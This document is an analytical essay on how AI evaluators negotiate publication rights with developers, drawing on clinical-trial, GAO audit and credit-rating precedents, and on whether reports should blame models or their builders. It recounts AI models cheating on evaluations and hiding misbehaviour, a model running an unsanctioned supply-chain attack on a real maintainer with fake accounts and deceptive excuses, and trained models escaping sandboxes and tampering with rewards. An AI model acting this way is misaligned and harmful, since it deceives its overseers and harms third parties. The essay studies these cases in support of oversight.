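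*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994–95. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints, such as the sponsor's right to review the manuscript or have its views represented. None of the published papers mentioned these constraints.

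All 44 trials had led to a publication, so the sample couldn't include any that a sponsor had blocked completely. The sample is good evidence of what sponsors were allowed to do, but not of how often they did it.

Some sponsors may not have needed a veto over the paper. In 16 of the trials, the sponsor could see the data as it came in, and in 16 others it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. Stopping a trial early leaves the investigators with less to publish, much as an AI developer that quietly withdraws from an assessment leaves the assessors with less to publish.

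Sponsors had at least as much control ten years later. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor" (2006)*, a blog post on the study, reports on a second sample of 44 protocols from 2004. The sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 61% of them, and another 32% had other constraints.

*Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that the researchers used Danish protocols because they couldn't get access to British ones. After they published, a national drug industry body publicly attacked them and formally accused them of scientific misconduct. But a separate team has since found similar constraints in a much larger sample.

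That team, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. All the trials had some industry involvement, and 456 of the protocols mentioned an agreement about publication:

| Agreement in the protocol | Protocols | Trials with a published article |
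|---|---|---|
| The company could reject or at least review a manuscript | 393 | 240 (61%) |
| No constraints | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| A separate document that the researchers could not see | 24 | – |

The 86% in the first row is the share of agreements with either a veto or a review right. Kasenda and colleagues had meant to count the two separately, but combined them because the wording was often too ambiguous to tell them apart.

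Trials without constraints were more likely to be published in a journal, as one would expect if some companies had blocked papers. But only 39 trials had no constraints, so the difference could well be due to chance. The team also didn't ask investigators whether companies had used their rights, and said it couldn't estimate how far the agreements had changed, delayed or prevented publication.

The evidence on what readers learned is much stronger. The team could see the terms for 268 published trials, and the papers for 197 of them (74%) didn't mention the agreement. Another 25 papers suggested the investigators had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials restricted publication. Some of these statements may have been honest, since an investigator might not regard a right to review as a restriction. Even so, readers couldn't safely rely on a paper's statement that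 its authors were independent.

A company could also influence a paper without using any formal right. Company employees co-authored 67% of the 388 published articles the team found, including 14 of the 37 that suggested unrestricted publication rights. An AI developer has a similar opportunity when it edits an evaluator's summary for its own system card.

Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) counted some of these rights separately in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*. They used freedom of information requests to get documents on 42 Danish trials with industry involvement from late 2012 and early 2013.

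| What the sponsor could do | Trials |
|---|---|
| Review a manuscript before publication | 30 (71%) |
| Delay publication | 21 (50%) |
| Make comments that the investigators had to follow | 13 (31%) |
| Make comments that the investigators could ignore | 14 (33%) |
| Own all the data | 20 (48%), and unclear in 16 more |

The right to make binding comments is probably the most worrying for readers. It lets a sponsor change a paper's conclusions and leave the investigators' names on them, whereas a veto only lets the sponsor stop the paper.

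Control over publication depended heavily on who ran and paid for the trial. Of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored, 29 had explicit constraints on publication, compared with one of the ten that it partly sponsored. Kasenda and colleagues found a similar difference.

None of the consent documents for the 30 trials with constraints mentioned these constraints to patients, although many people join trials to help others and might care whether the results are published. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols, so they couldn't share their detailed data with anyone who wanted to check it.

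### What the journal editors did

Medical journals have tried to change these terms. In 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The committee's members said they would not publish studies whose conditions allowed the sponsor to withhold publication or have sole control of the data. They accepted that a sponsor might need a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to review a manuscript and protect its patents.

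Universities found it hard to put the editors' guidelines into their contracts. Duke Health reported on a survey of 108 US medical schools that began in November 2001. Kevin Schulman, who led the survey, told HealthDay that compliance with the guidelines was very low. University lawyers complained of feeling "powerless" to change the contracts, and Schulman said sponsors were almost in a position to tell them to take it or leave it.

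A later survey was more encouraging. Of the 107 US medical schools that responded in 2004, about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish, according to Kasenda and colleagues. But a university's stated policy may differ from what its researchers sign, and the Danish trials of 2012–13 suggest that sponsors in some countries kept a lot of control long after the editorial.

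The committee's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their ability to analyse it and publish independently. Journals may ask to see the agreements in confidence, and authors should declare any restrictions on submission. ICMJE (2026) announced in January that it had updated its guidance on sponsor agreements. It also added a section on data, which says research agreements should explicitly give authors access to the data behind their results.

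These rules are stricter than anything AI evaluators have agreed among themselves, but the ICMJE has no authority to monitor or enforce them. A journal can refuse a paper, but it can't help an investigator whose sponsor blocks submission.

### Public audit

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Government auditing standards require it to let the audited agency comment on a draft, and its protocols for dealing with agencies describe how it does this (GAO, 2019).

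After finishing its analysis and before sending the draft, GAO meets the agency to confirm that the key information is current, correct and complete. It may discuss possible recommendations at this meeting, but it doesn't provide them in writing.

The agency then generally gets between 7 and 30 days to comment on the draft. GAO sets the deadline based on when Congress needs the report and how much the two sides have already discussed, although some bodies have a legal right to 30 days. In rare cases the head of GAO can allow longer, if the agency shows that it needs the time and that the extension will probably make the report more accurate. If the agency misses the deadline, GAO can issue the report without its comments and explain why they are missing.

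GAO asks for a single position from the whole agency, with reasons for any disagreement. An agency that disputes a finding also has to send documentary evidence for GAO to check. GAO revises the draft where it thinks the agency is right. Otherwise it reports the disagreement and states its own view. It typically reprints the agency's letter in an appendix but leaves out technical comments, so readers don't see every small correction.

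A federal statute also requires GAO's final report to state any significant change GAO made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments, and the reasons for the change (the text is on govinfo, the US government's publications site). Readers can then judge whether the agency corrected a mistake or talked GAO out of a fair criticism.

When GAO sends a draft to an agency, it also offers a copy to the members of Congress who asked for the work. If the agency then persuades GAO to soften a finding, those members may already have read the stronger version.

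GAO can skip asking for comments if early disclosure would put people at risk or compromise the work. If it fears a leak, it can have officials read the draft with its staff present and hand back every copy.

The agency has the most power over secret material. GAO relies on the agency to mark what is classified or sensitive in the draft, and it doesn't post reports containing such material on its website. An agency could in principle use this to hide an embarrassing finding, just as an AI developer could misuse a right to redact. But GAO can give the full report to people with the right clearance and a need to know, and it generally publishes the title if the title is unclassified. By contrast, Anthropic refused to show a House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's November assessment.

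All this comes from GAO's own rules and the law, so we can't tell from it how often agencies persuade GAO to drop a finding it should have kept. But the required statement of changes would make that much easier to study than it is in clinical trials.

### Credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A lower rating can make borrowing more expensive for companies and governments that issue bonds. In the EU, *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires the agencies' senior management to keep ratings independent of political and economic influence.

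The EU's original rule required a credit rating agency to tell the issuer about a rating, and the main grounds for it, at least 12 hours before publication. In 2013 the EU lengthened this to a full working day. The amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex) also extended the accuracy requirements to rating outlooks, an agency's view of where a rating may go next, because outlooks affect markets in much the same way as ratings.

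The notice is meant only to let the issuer point out factual errors. Suppose an agency plans to downgrade a company because it believes the company must repay €2 billion next year. If the real figure is €200 million, the finance department can say so within an hour and send the loan agreement. If the company just thinks the agency is too pessimistic about its industry, it can complain, but the rule doesn't entitle it to delay the rating or have its objection published.

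The short notice makes sense for information that can move market prices, since every extra hour gives someone more time to leak it or trade on it. It probably also works because issuers know their own accounts well.

The regulation excludes private ratings that an agency produces to order, gives only to the person who ordered them, and doesn't intend for the public (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). A borrower could presumably order a private rating and say nothing about it if the result was bad. So the rule protects a rating that an agency has decided to publish, but it doesn't make the agency publish everything it finds.

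### Who has the final say

The examined party reads or hears the findings early in all three fields, but it has very different powers:

| Field | Who can delay | Who can change the findings | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The sponsor, in half of the 42 Danish trials from 2012–13 | The sponsor, in 31% of the same trials, through binding comments | The sponsor, in half of the 44 Danish trials from 1994–95 |
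| US public audit | The head of GAO, in rare cases, or the members of Congress who asked for the report, for up to 30 days | GAO, after considering the agency's comments | Not the agency, though it can keep classified or sensitive material from the public |
| EU credit rating | Nobody, beyond the one working day of notice | The rating agency, if the issuer points out an error | Not the issuer, once the agency has decided to publish |

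At GAO and the rating agencies, the examined party can correct mistakes but has no veto. This weakens the argument that AI developers need approval rights to keep reports accurate. It doesn't address the argument that developers would refuse access without those rights, because GAO and the rating agencies work under laws that mostly have no equivalent for AI evaluators.

### How well the comparison holds for AI

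The biggest difference between these fields and AI auditing is access. GAO has a legal right to an agency's records and can enforce it in court, so an agency can't respond to a harsh report by keeping the auditors out next time. A rating agency can learn a lot from published accounts even if the issuer doesn't cooperate. No law yet compels most of the access that AI evaluators need, so a developer could accept all of GAO's rules in one contract and then decline to sign another.

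Clinical trials are the closest match, because the sponsor controls the drug and often the data and money. Many AI evaluators, though, including METR, don't take developers' money, which should make them less dependent than an investigator whose trial is company-funded. But an investigator usually works for a university with other research to draw on, while an evaluator of frontier models depends on a handful of developers.

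There are also few AI evaluators with the skills to do this work, but the survey of medical schools suggests that having more of them wouldn't be enough to secure better terms. There were more than a hundred schools, and their lawyers still felt powerless, probably because a company that disliked one school's contract could take its trial to another. More AI evaluators could make the terms worse if they competed for access by offering developers more control. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they all insisted on the same minimum terms.

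Medical journals could act against contracts that let a sponsor block publication, because investigators need to publish and the editors could all refuse studies done under such contracts. AI evaluators usually publish on their own websites or in a developer's system card, so no editor can turn them away. A regulator or a large customer might be able to play that role by disregarding any evaluation whose terms allowed the developer to block it.

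Trial sponsors had to send their protocols to an ethics committee before anyone knew the results, so Kasenda and colleagues could count the trials that never reached a journal and catch papers that contradicted their own protocols. Nobody could repeat the study for AI today, because AI evaluators have no such archive of protocols and OpenAI's supplier terms make the agreement itself confidential.

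A restriction on publishing that would look suspicious in medicine may be reasonable in AI, because drug companies mostly want to protect commercial secrets, whereas some AI findings are dangerous to publish. Kasenda and colleagues accepted that investigators sometimes have to wait to publish, for instance while a company applies for a patent or until the main results of a large trial are out. But they set two conditions that would also suit AI: any delay should have a time limit, and citing confidentiality without further explanation can't justify one.

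Some lessons don't depend on legal access. Clinical trials give a strong reason to publish the actual terms of an evaluation, because so many trial papers omitted or contradicted theirs. METR's notes on independence are much better than most of those papers, but they appear only if METR chooses to write them and the developer allows it. An evaluator also needs rights over its own data. If the developer owns the results, as many trial sponsors did, removing its veto over the report may not change much.

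GAO's deadline would work in an AI contract as long as the developer agreed to it before seeing any findings. The EU's limit on the purpose of the notice is also worth copying, though one working day is too short for most AI evaluations.

The statement of changes is probably the easiest practice to adopt, because it requires no extra access and reveals few secrets. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack told readers that they had edited their report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, but they didn't list the edits. GAO's rule would have required them to report and explain any significant change to a finding or conclusion, but not to list changes in tone.

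## Why reports criticise the model rather than its builders

When GAO finds a problem, it criticises the agency responsible, whereas evaluators who test AI models usually criticise the model. A model-behaviour finding describes what a model did, such as "The model lied in 12 of 100 tests." "The company released the model without checking whether it lied" is a company-level finding, because it describes a developer's decision. Readers can learn from a model-behaviour finding that something is wrong without learning whose decision caused it.

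### How METR described GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in a test or uses a method that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. This cheating made METR's estimates of Sol's abilities vary widely. Even after METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the resulting estimate of 71 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

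METR attributed the cheating to the model, which it said had "some overt undesirable propensities, including cheating and concealing misbehavior". It credited OpenAI with catching these propensities, noting that the company had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, extensively monitored its own staff's use of the model, and told METR about the incidents it found.

OpenAI looks fairly good here, although it also trained the model that cheated. METR could have written, with no extra evidence, that OpenAI had built a model that cheated more than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. To say that OpenAI had trained the model carelessly, METR would have needed to know much more about why it cheated. METR noted that the wording of its own prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It had also focused on what Sol could do, and much less on whether Sol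 reliably acts as intended (its alignment).

The praise for OpenAI is harder to check than the criticism of the model. The incidents show that OpenAI's monitoring caught some bad behaviour, but not what share of it. METR infers that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. This is plausible for a model that misbehaves openly, but a model might hide systematic power-seeking better than it hides cheating.

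METR saw this problem and raised a company-level question about it, but couldn't answer it. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR added that an ordinary pre-release test can't show whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

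### Who was to blame for Mythos 5's attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models the hacking challenge of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour.

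AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted routes and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then inferred that the target got its software from GitHub, a code-sharing site. It picked a project whose real maintainer was not involved in the test, submitted malicious code, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

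AISI blamed both the model and itself in August. It said the agent pursued its goal persistently and deceived people without being told to. But it said some prompts were misconfigured, so the agent believed it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. It admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. It did not discuss how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.

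AISI's second report was almost entirely about the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

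With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues called this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though plenty of human programmers have such a file. The researchers catalogued 15 types of bad argument about the maintainer, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated.

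They suggested that training might have favoured models that reason like this, but said their evidence was indirect because they lacked information about the training. They recommended that people with access to it investigate further.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. The company noted that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off. It also called its own model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

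The most specific criticism of Anthropic came from Anthropic itself, eight weeks earlier. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had called for a conversation about how to test such agents safely. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also listed the company's own failings. Anthropic had spent months hardening its security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It also suspected that flaws in its training had contributed. Not every remark in the post applies to AISI's test, because the post also covered three earlier incidents in which a misconfigured test had accidentally let Claude models reach the internet.

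| Account | The model | The test set-up | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, August | Persistent, and deceptive without being told to be | Open internet, filters off, faulty prompts, no live monitoring | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, August | Motivated reasoning and recklessness | Contributed | Overlooked outside tests, and had some flawed training tasks |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, October | Motivated reasoning, and actions that contradicted its answers | AISI covered this separately | Training may have favoured finishing the task, but the evidence is indirect |
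| Anthropic, October | Severe dishonesty | Internet on, safeguards off | Better training may explain why newer models did better |

AISI's two reports also show that blaming the model can protect the evaluator. AISI designed the test, so it had a reason to write mostly about the model. It did publish an account of its own mistakes first, in some detail, and AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. But someone who read only the October investigation would learn little about AISI's mistakes.

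Outsiders disagreed about how much AISI had done wrong. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". He heads Apollo Research, which does similar tests, so he knows what is normal in the field but also has an interest in defending it.

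### Reasons to focus on the model

The best reason is that an evaluator can observe a model and then test it again. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the continuation of the attack 225 times for each model, changing only the summary. An evaluator can't repeat a company's decision to approve a release in this way. Sources partly state this reason. Järviniemi and colleagues said that explaining the causes would take detailed information about training, which they didn't have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warned that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk.

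Evaluators do attribute motives to models, though. Järviniemi and colleagues thought Mythos 5 was probably motivated by completing its task, but admitted that this was hard to analyse. They would presumably have wanted much better evidence before attributing a motive to a manager at Anthropic. This difference in standards is mostly fair, because they had the model's full written reasoning and could change its circumstances to see what it did.

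Evaluators also say that they set out to study the model. METR wrote that its work on Sol focused on capabilities, and AISI describes its role as evaluating what frontier models can do. Nobody asked either of them to judge how the developer was run. AISI thought it was important that Mythos 5 invented fake people because no employee had told it to. A report that began with Anthropic's management might have obscured that fact, which was the most surprising one.

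Evaluators may criticise the model rather than its builders to reduce legal risk, but this is an inference. A company could sue an evaluator for writing that its managers were negligent, and a person harmed by the model could cite the same sentence in a claim against the company. The risk is probably real, since The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability, and Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. But neither reports that evaluators criticise models for this reason.

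There is more direct evidence that evaluators worry about losing access. METR has said that its wish to keep good relationships affected its Frontier Risk Report, in which it avoided comparing companies. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, argued on the forum LessWrong that making companies easy to compare gives them more reason not to share private information. A reader replied that evaluators were in the same position as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron because it couldn't afford to lose the client. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but said Redwood didn't depend much on official relationships with developers.

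Access probably matters to AISI too. As a government body, it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it needs developers to switch off their filters and supply the model's full reasoning. Still, it published a damaging report about a major developer's model, and there is no evidence that it would have said more about Anthropic if its access had been secure. For both METR's Sol report and AISI's investigation, the claim that access influenced what they criticised is an inference.

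Model tests also make comparison easier. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the same 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
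| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

An evaluator would struggle to make a table like this comparing how carefully two companies decide on releases, because the companies keep different records and may show outsiders different parts of them. This may explain why evaluators focus on models. That is again an inference, though Buck classed dangerous-capability tests as easy to compare and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as hard to compare.

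Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so the 8% figure may be too low. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, and it might behave differently if they seemed real.

Finally, a developer's staff may find it easier to accept criticism of the model than of their colleagues. Engineers who read that Mythos 5 attacks in 60% of simulations can start working on the problem. If the report calls the training team reckless, they may start by defending their colleagues, and the company may hand the draft to its lawyers. No source states this reason, but it fits Anthropic's willingness to call its own model severely dishonest, since few companies would write that about an employee. However, the facial-analysis audits named companies, which still improved their products. Anthropic also admitted mistakes by its own reviewers, though without naming anyone.

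### The decisions behind the behaviour

A fair objection to this focus is that a model does not control how it is made. Developers choose its training, the tests it must pass, who can use it and with what safeguards. A report that blames only the model may therefore obscure who should act.

Anthropic's August post is the best evidence for this objection. Much of a modern model's training takes place in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If the model can get the reward by cheating, training may teach it to cheat. Anthropic said that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and allowed them back only after repairs. But human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than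 they should have.

Anthropic then tested whether such flaws could cause serious misbehaviour. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked third parties. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

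This is good evidence that a developer's training decisions can produce behaviour like Mythos 5's, but weaker evidence that they did so in this case. Anthropic presented the link to the incidents as a hypothesis and said that cheating in training was not the sole cause.

If the hypothesis is right, the people who approve training environments should act. A reader who learns only that Mythos 5 attacked a stranger would probably conclude that Anthropic should fix or replace Mythos 5. Anthropic could do that and still have a review process that lets flawed environments through.

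The later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never attacked in AISI's simulations. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell, because these models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The attack rates alone can't show whether Anthropic fixed the problem or its new models became better at recognising tests. Anthropic probably has the best evidence about what changed between the models.

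Naming a model's builder is fair and easy, but it doesn't tell readers which decision went wrong. Readers often know the builder anyway. A defender of model-level reporting could reply that everyone knows who makes Claude, and few readers of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) will have wondered who made the model, although the headline doesn't mention OpenAI. Some reports do name the builder. The Record began its story on the July incident with an agent "built by Anthropic".

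A better defence is that the problem may not be specific to one company. Six of the eight models in AISI's simulations, including models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to deliver malicious code, and Meta and Google have reported their own incidents. If methods that all developers share cause the behaviour, a report that singled out Anthropic's reviewers would mislead people in a different way. The large differences between models suggest that choices within a company matter too, though differences in ability may explain some of the gaps. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, so its 0% result doesn't mean OpenAI trained it well.

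The objection seems right about what readers need but too hard on evaluators, who often can't see the company's decisions. It is stronger when an evaluator has seen those decisions, or when it praises them while criticising only the model, as METR's Sol report did to some extent.

### Four abstraction errors

A finding about a model can be accurate and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of this "abstraction error", which means judging a whole company by only one part of it.

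An auditor may examine a developer's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, a problem called portfolio blindness. Developers run many models at once, including internal research versions and versions for particular customers. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against cyber misuse, while selected partners use Mythos 5 without them. If an auditor correctly reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 work well, a reader could wrongly conclude that Anthropic has the risk of AI hacking under control.

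Configuration drift happens when the system changes after the test. The model itself can stay the same while the developer gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or rewrites its standing instructions. Suppose an evaluator tests a model that can't browse the web and finds that it never contacts strangers. If the developer switches on browsing a month later, the finding on the evaluator's website will describe a configuration that is no longer in use.

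Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety and security. In the July incident, for example, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time and cleaned up after each run would have missed this.

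A boundary mismatch also arises when a developer protects its product well but its secrets poorly. An auditor might find strong log-ins, usage limits and abuse monitoring on a company's public service without checking who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

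Most of these examples make a company look safer than it is, but a damning finding can also mislead. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its filters off and with internet access, which is not how the public uses Anthropic's models. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the 60% attack rate about what the model will try, but much less about how often a customer's agent would succeed. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that strong controls can keep a worrying model low-risk.

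Their remedy is to audit the whole company. An auditor would look at its models and systems, at its computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and at how it makes and records decisions. The hardware matters because a large, unannounced training run could be the company's biggest risk. Staff interviews can reveal a habit of cutting corners that no document mentions.

Assessing a developer takes far more time and access than testing its model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, an auditor typically spends a few weeks or months on one system. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, an auditor spends at least several months, interviews staff across the company and sees records of decisions and past incidents. METR's November assessment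 of Anthropic went some way towards this level, although it mostly concerned the pace of research.

Evaluators know about this problem. Three of the paper's contributors work at METR and two at Apollo Research, though contributors didn't have to agree with everything in it. The case for company-level audits as a goal looks strong, but it is not a reason to stop testing models. An auditor who knew how a company made every decision but had never tested its models would also miss a great deal.

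### Scorecards that grade companies

Some organisations already judge companies directly. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, SaferAI rates the maturity of companies' risk management, and AI Lab Watch has rated developers on areas such as security. All three base their judgements on existing evidence and don't run the kind of model tests that METR and AISI do.

Buck classed all three as easy to compare across developers and noted that they don't rely on companies' private information, so readers can check the evidence behind a score. This is an advantage over METR's November assessment, in which Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Scorecard authors also have little access to lose, which probably makes it easier for them to give bad marks.

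SaferAI assesses whether a company is preparing for future risks, while the other two scorecards also cover how it is handling current ones. Buck saw a drawback in each approach. Current risks may look minor until shortly before they become severe, so a good mark for handling them may come too late to be useful. A mark for preparedness depends on a contentious view of what future AI will be like, so a company can reject the mark by rejecting that view.

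The main weakness of scorecards is that companies don't publish everything. An author who finds nothing about a company's security can give it a low score or make a best guess, and people disagree about which is right.

AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the scorecard less credible or less usable. Staff who believe their employer's security is good will probably take a scorecard's other ratings less seriously if it rates that security as poor. Buck thought that giving companies low scores for disclosing little makes it easier for them to discredit the scorecard, especially among people who can see private evidence.

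But best guesses benefit companies with something to hide. Suppose four companies deserve 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for security, and none of them discloses anything. An author who knows only the general range gives each of them the average, 5, so the two worst companies gain by staying silent.

In theory, the companies' own incentives can solve this problem. The company that deserves an 8 has a reason to publish its evidence. Once it has, the average for the other three is 4, so the company that deserves a 6 publishes too. The average for the last two is now 3, which gives the company that deserves a 4 a reason to publish. Only the worst company stays silent, and the author can safely give it a 2. If disclosure had no drawbacks for the companies, a careful best guess and a penalty for silence would produce the same scores.

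Disclosing security measures has a downside, because attackers can read the scorecard too. In the example, the best company gains three points by publishing. If it values secrecy more than those points, it will publish nothing, and neither will the others. The author then learns very little from its silence. So AI Lab Watch's low rating was a reasonable way to press Google for information, but weak evidence that Google's security was poor.

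A company's silence is stronger evidence of a weakness when disclosure would carry little risk. Publishing a safety policy or naming outside evaluators doesn't help attackers, so an author can reasonably assume that a company that doesn't publish a policy has a weak one or none. Security details could help attackers, so it would be better to give two marks for security, one for what the company has shown and one for the author's best estimate, with a range. Google might then have got a low mark for disclosure and a much higher but uncertain one for security.

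Readers can learn from a scorecard that a company published no rules for outside testing, but not whether its model would attack a stranger. By testing Mythos 5, AISI could show that it would, but not whether Anthropic's rules were to blame. To learn about both the rules and the model's behaviour, readers have to combine scorecards with model tests, and they will still miss whatever the company has kept private.

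### Rewriting a model finding as a company finding

The July incident gives evaluators a simple model-behaviour finding:

> In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

A company-level version might read:

> Anthropic trained Mythos 5 in environments that its own monitors had flagged as flawed, which made the model more willing to attack real people to finish a task. Anthropic then let outsiders test the model with its safeguards off, without first requiring them to monitor it live.

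The published evidence doesn't establish this version, although some of it points that way. To support the model-behaviour finding, AISI needed transcripts of the runs and a definition of what was allowed. An evaluator would need much more to support the company-level version:

| Claim | Extra evidence needed | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 trained in flagged environments | Dated training records for this model | Anthropic said reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings, but not which models this affected |
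| The environments made it more willing to attack | A comparable model trained without them and put through the same test | Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments, on a different model |
| Anthropic didn't require live monitoring | The testing agreement and the messages about it | Anthropic asked testers to commit to monitoring after the incidents |

Even with this, the evaluator couldn't call Anthropic negligent without showing what Anthropic knew at the time. Anthropic has said its earlier system cards described motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An evaluator would want to know whether anyone raised these problems when Anthropic decided to give the model to outside testers, and what answer they got.

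It would also need a standard to judge Anthropic by. AISI said that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in frontier evaluations. If every developer allowed both, criticising the whole field would be more accurate than criticising Anthropic alone.

The evaluator should also check whether the behaviour was part of a pattern. Anthropic did this for four separate incidents in which tests built by another partner had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet. After a first automatic scan, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. An outsider would need access to those transcripts, or at least a random sample, to confirm the result.

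Anthropic should have a chance to reply. This matters more for the company-level version than for the original, because an evaluator could easily misread a training record or not know about a meeting that nobody took minutes of.

AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. The transcripts will help METR check what the model did, but they won't contain Anthropic's training records or its messages about safeguards. If METR doesn't get those, it could still publish a sentence that falls between the two versions:

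> Anthropic built a model that attacked real people during a test, AISI ran the test without live monitoring, and we could not examine the training decisions that may have contributed.

An evaluator could write that using evidence that is already public, and would be naming everyone who could prevent a repeat without accusing anyone of more than the evidence supports.

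## Rules that would settle publication terms in advance

An evaluator that wants to publish findings about a company usually has to negotiate the terms with that company, and has little bargaining power. Evaluators, lawmakers and some developers have proposed rules that would set some of these terms in advance. Most of the rules would improve access or make the terms public, but few would settle who controls the report.

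### Why voluntary terms favour the developer

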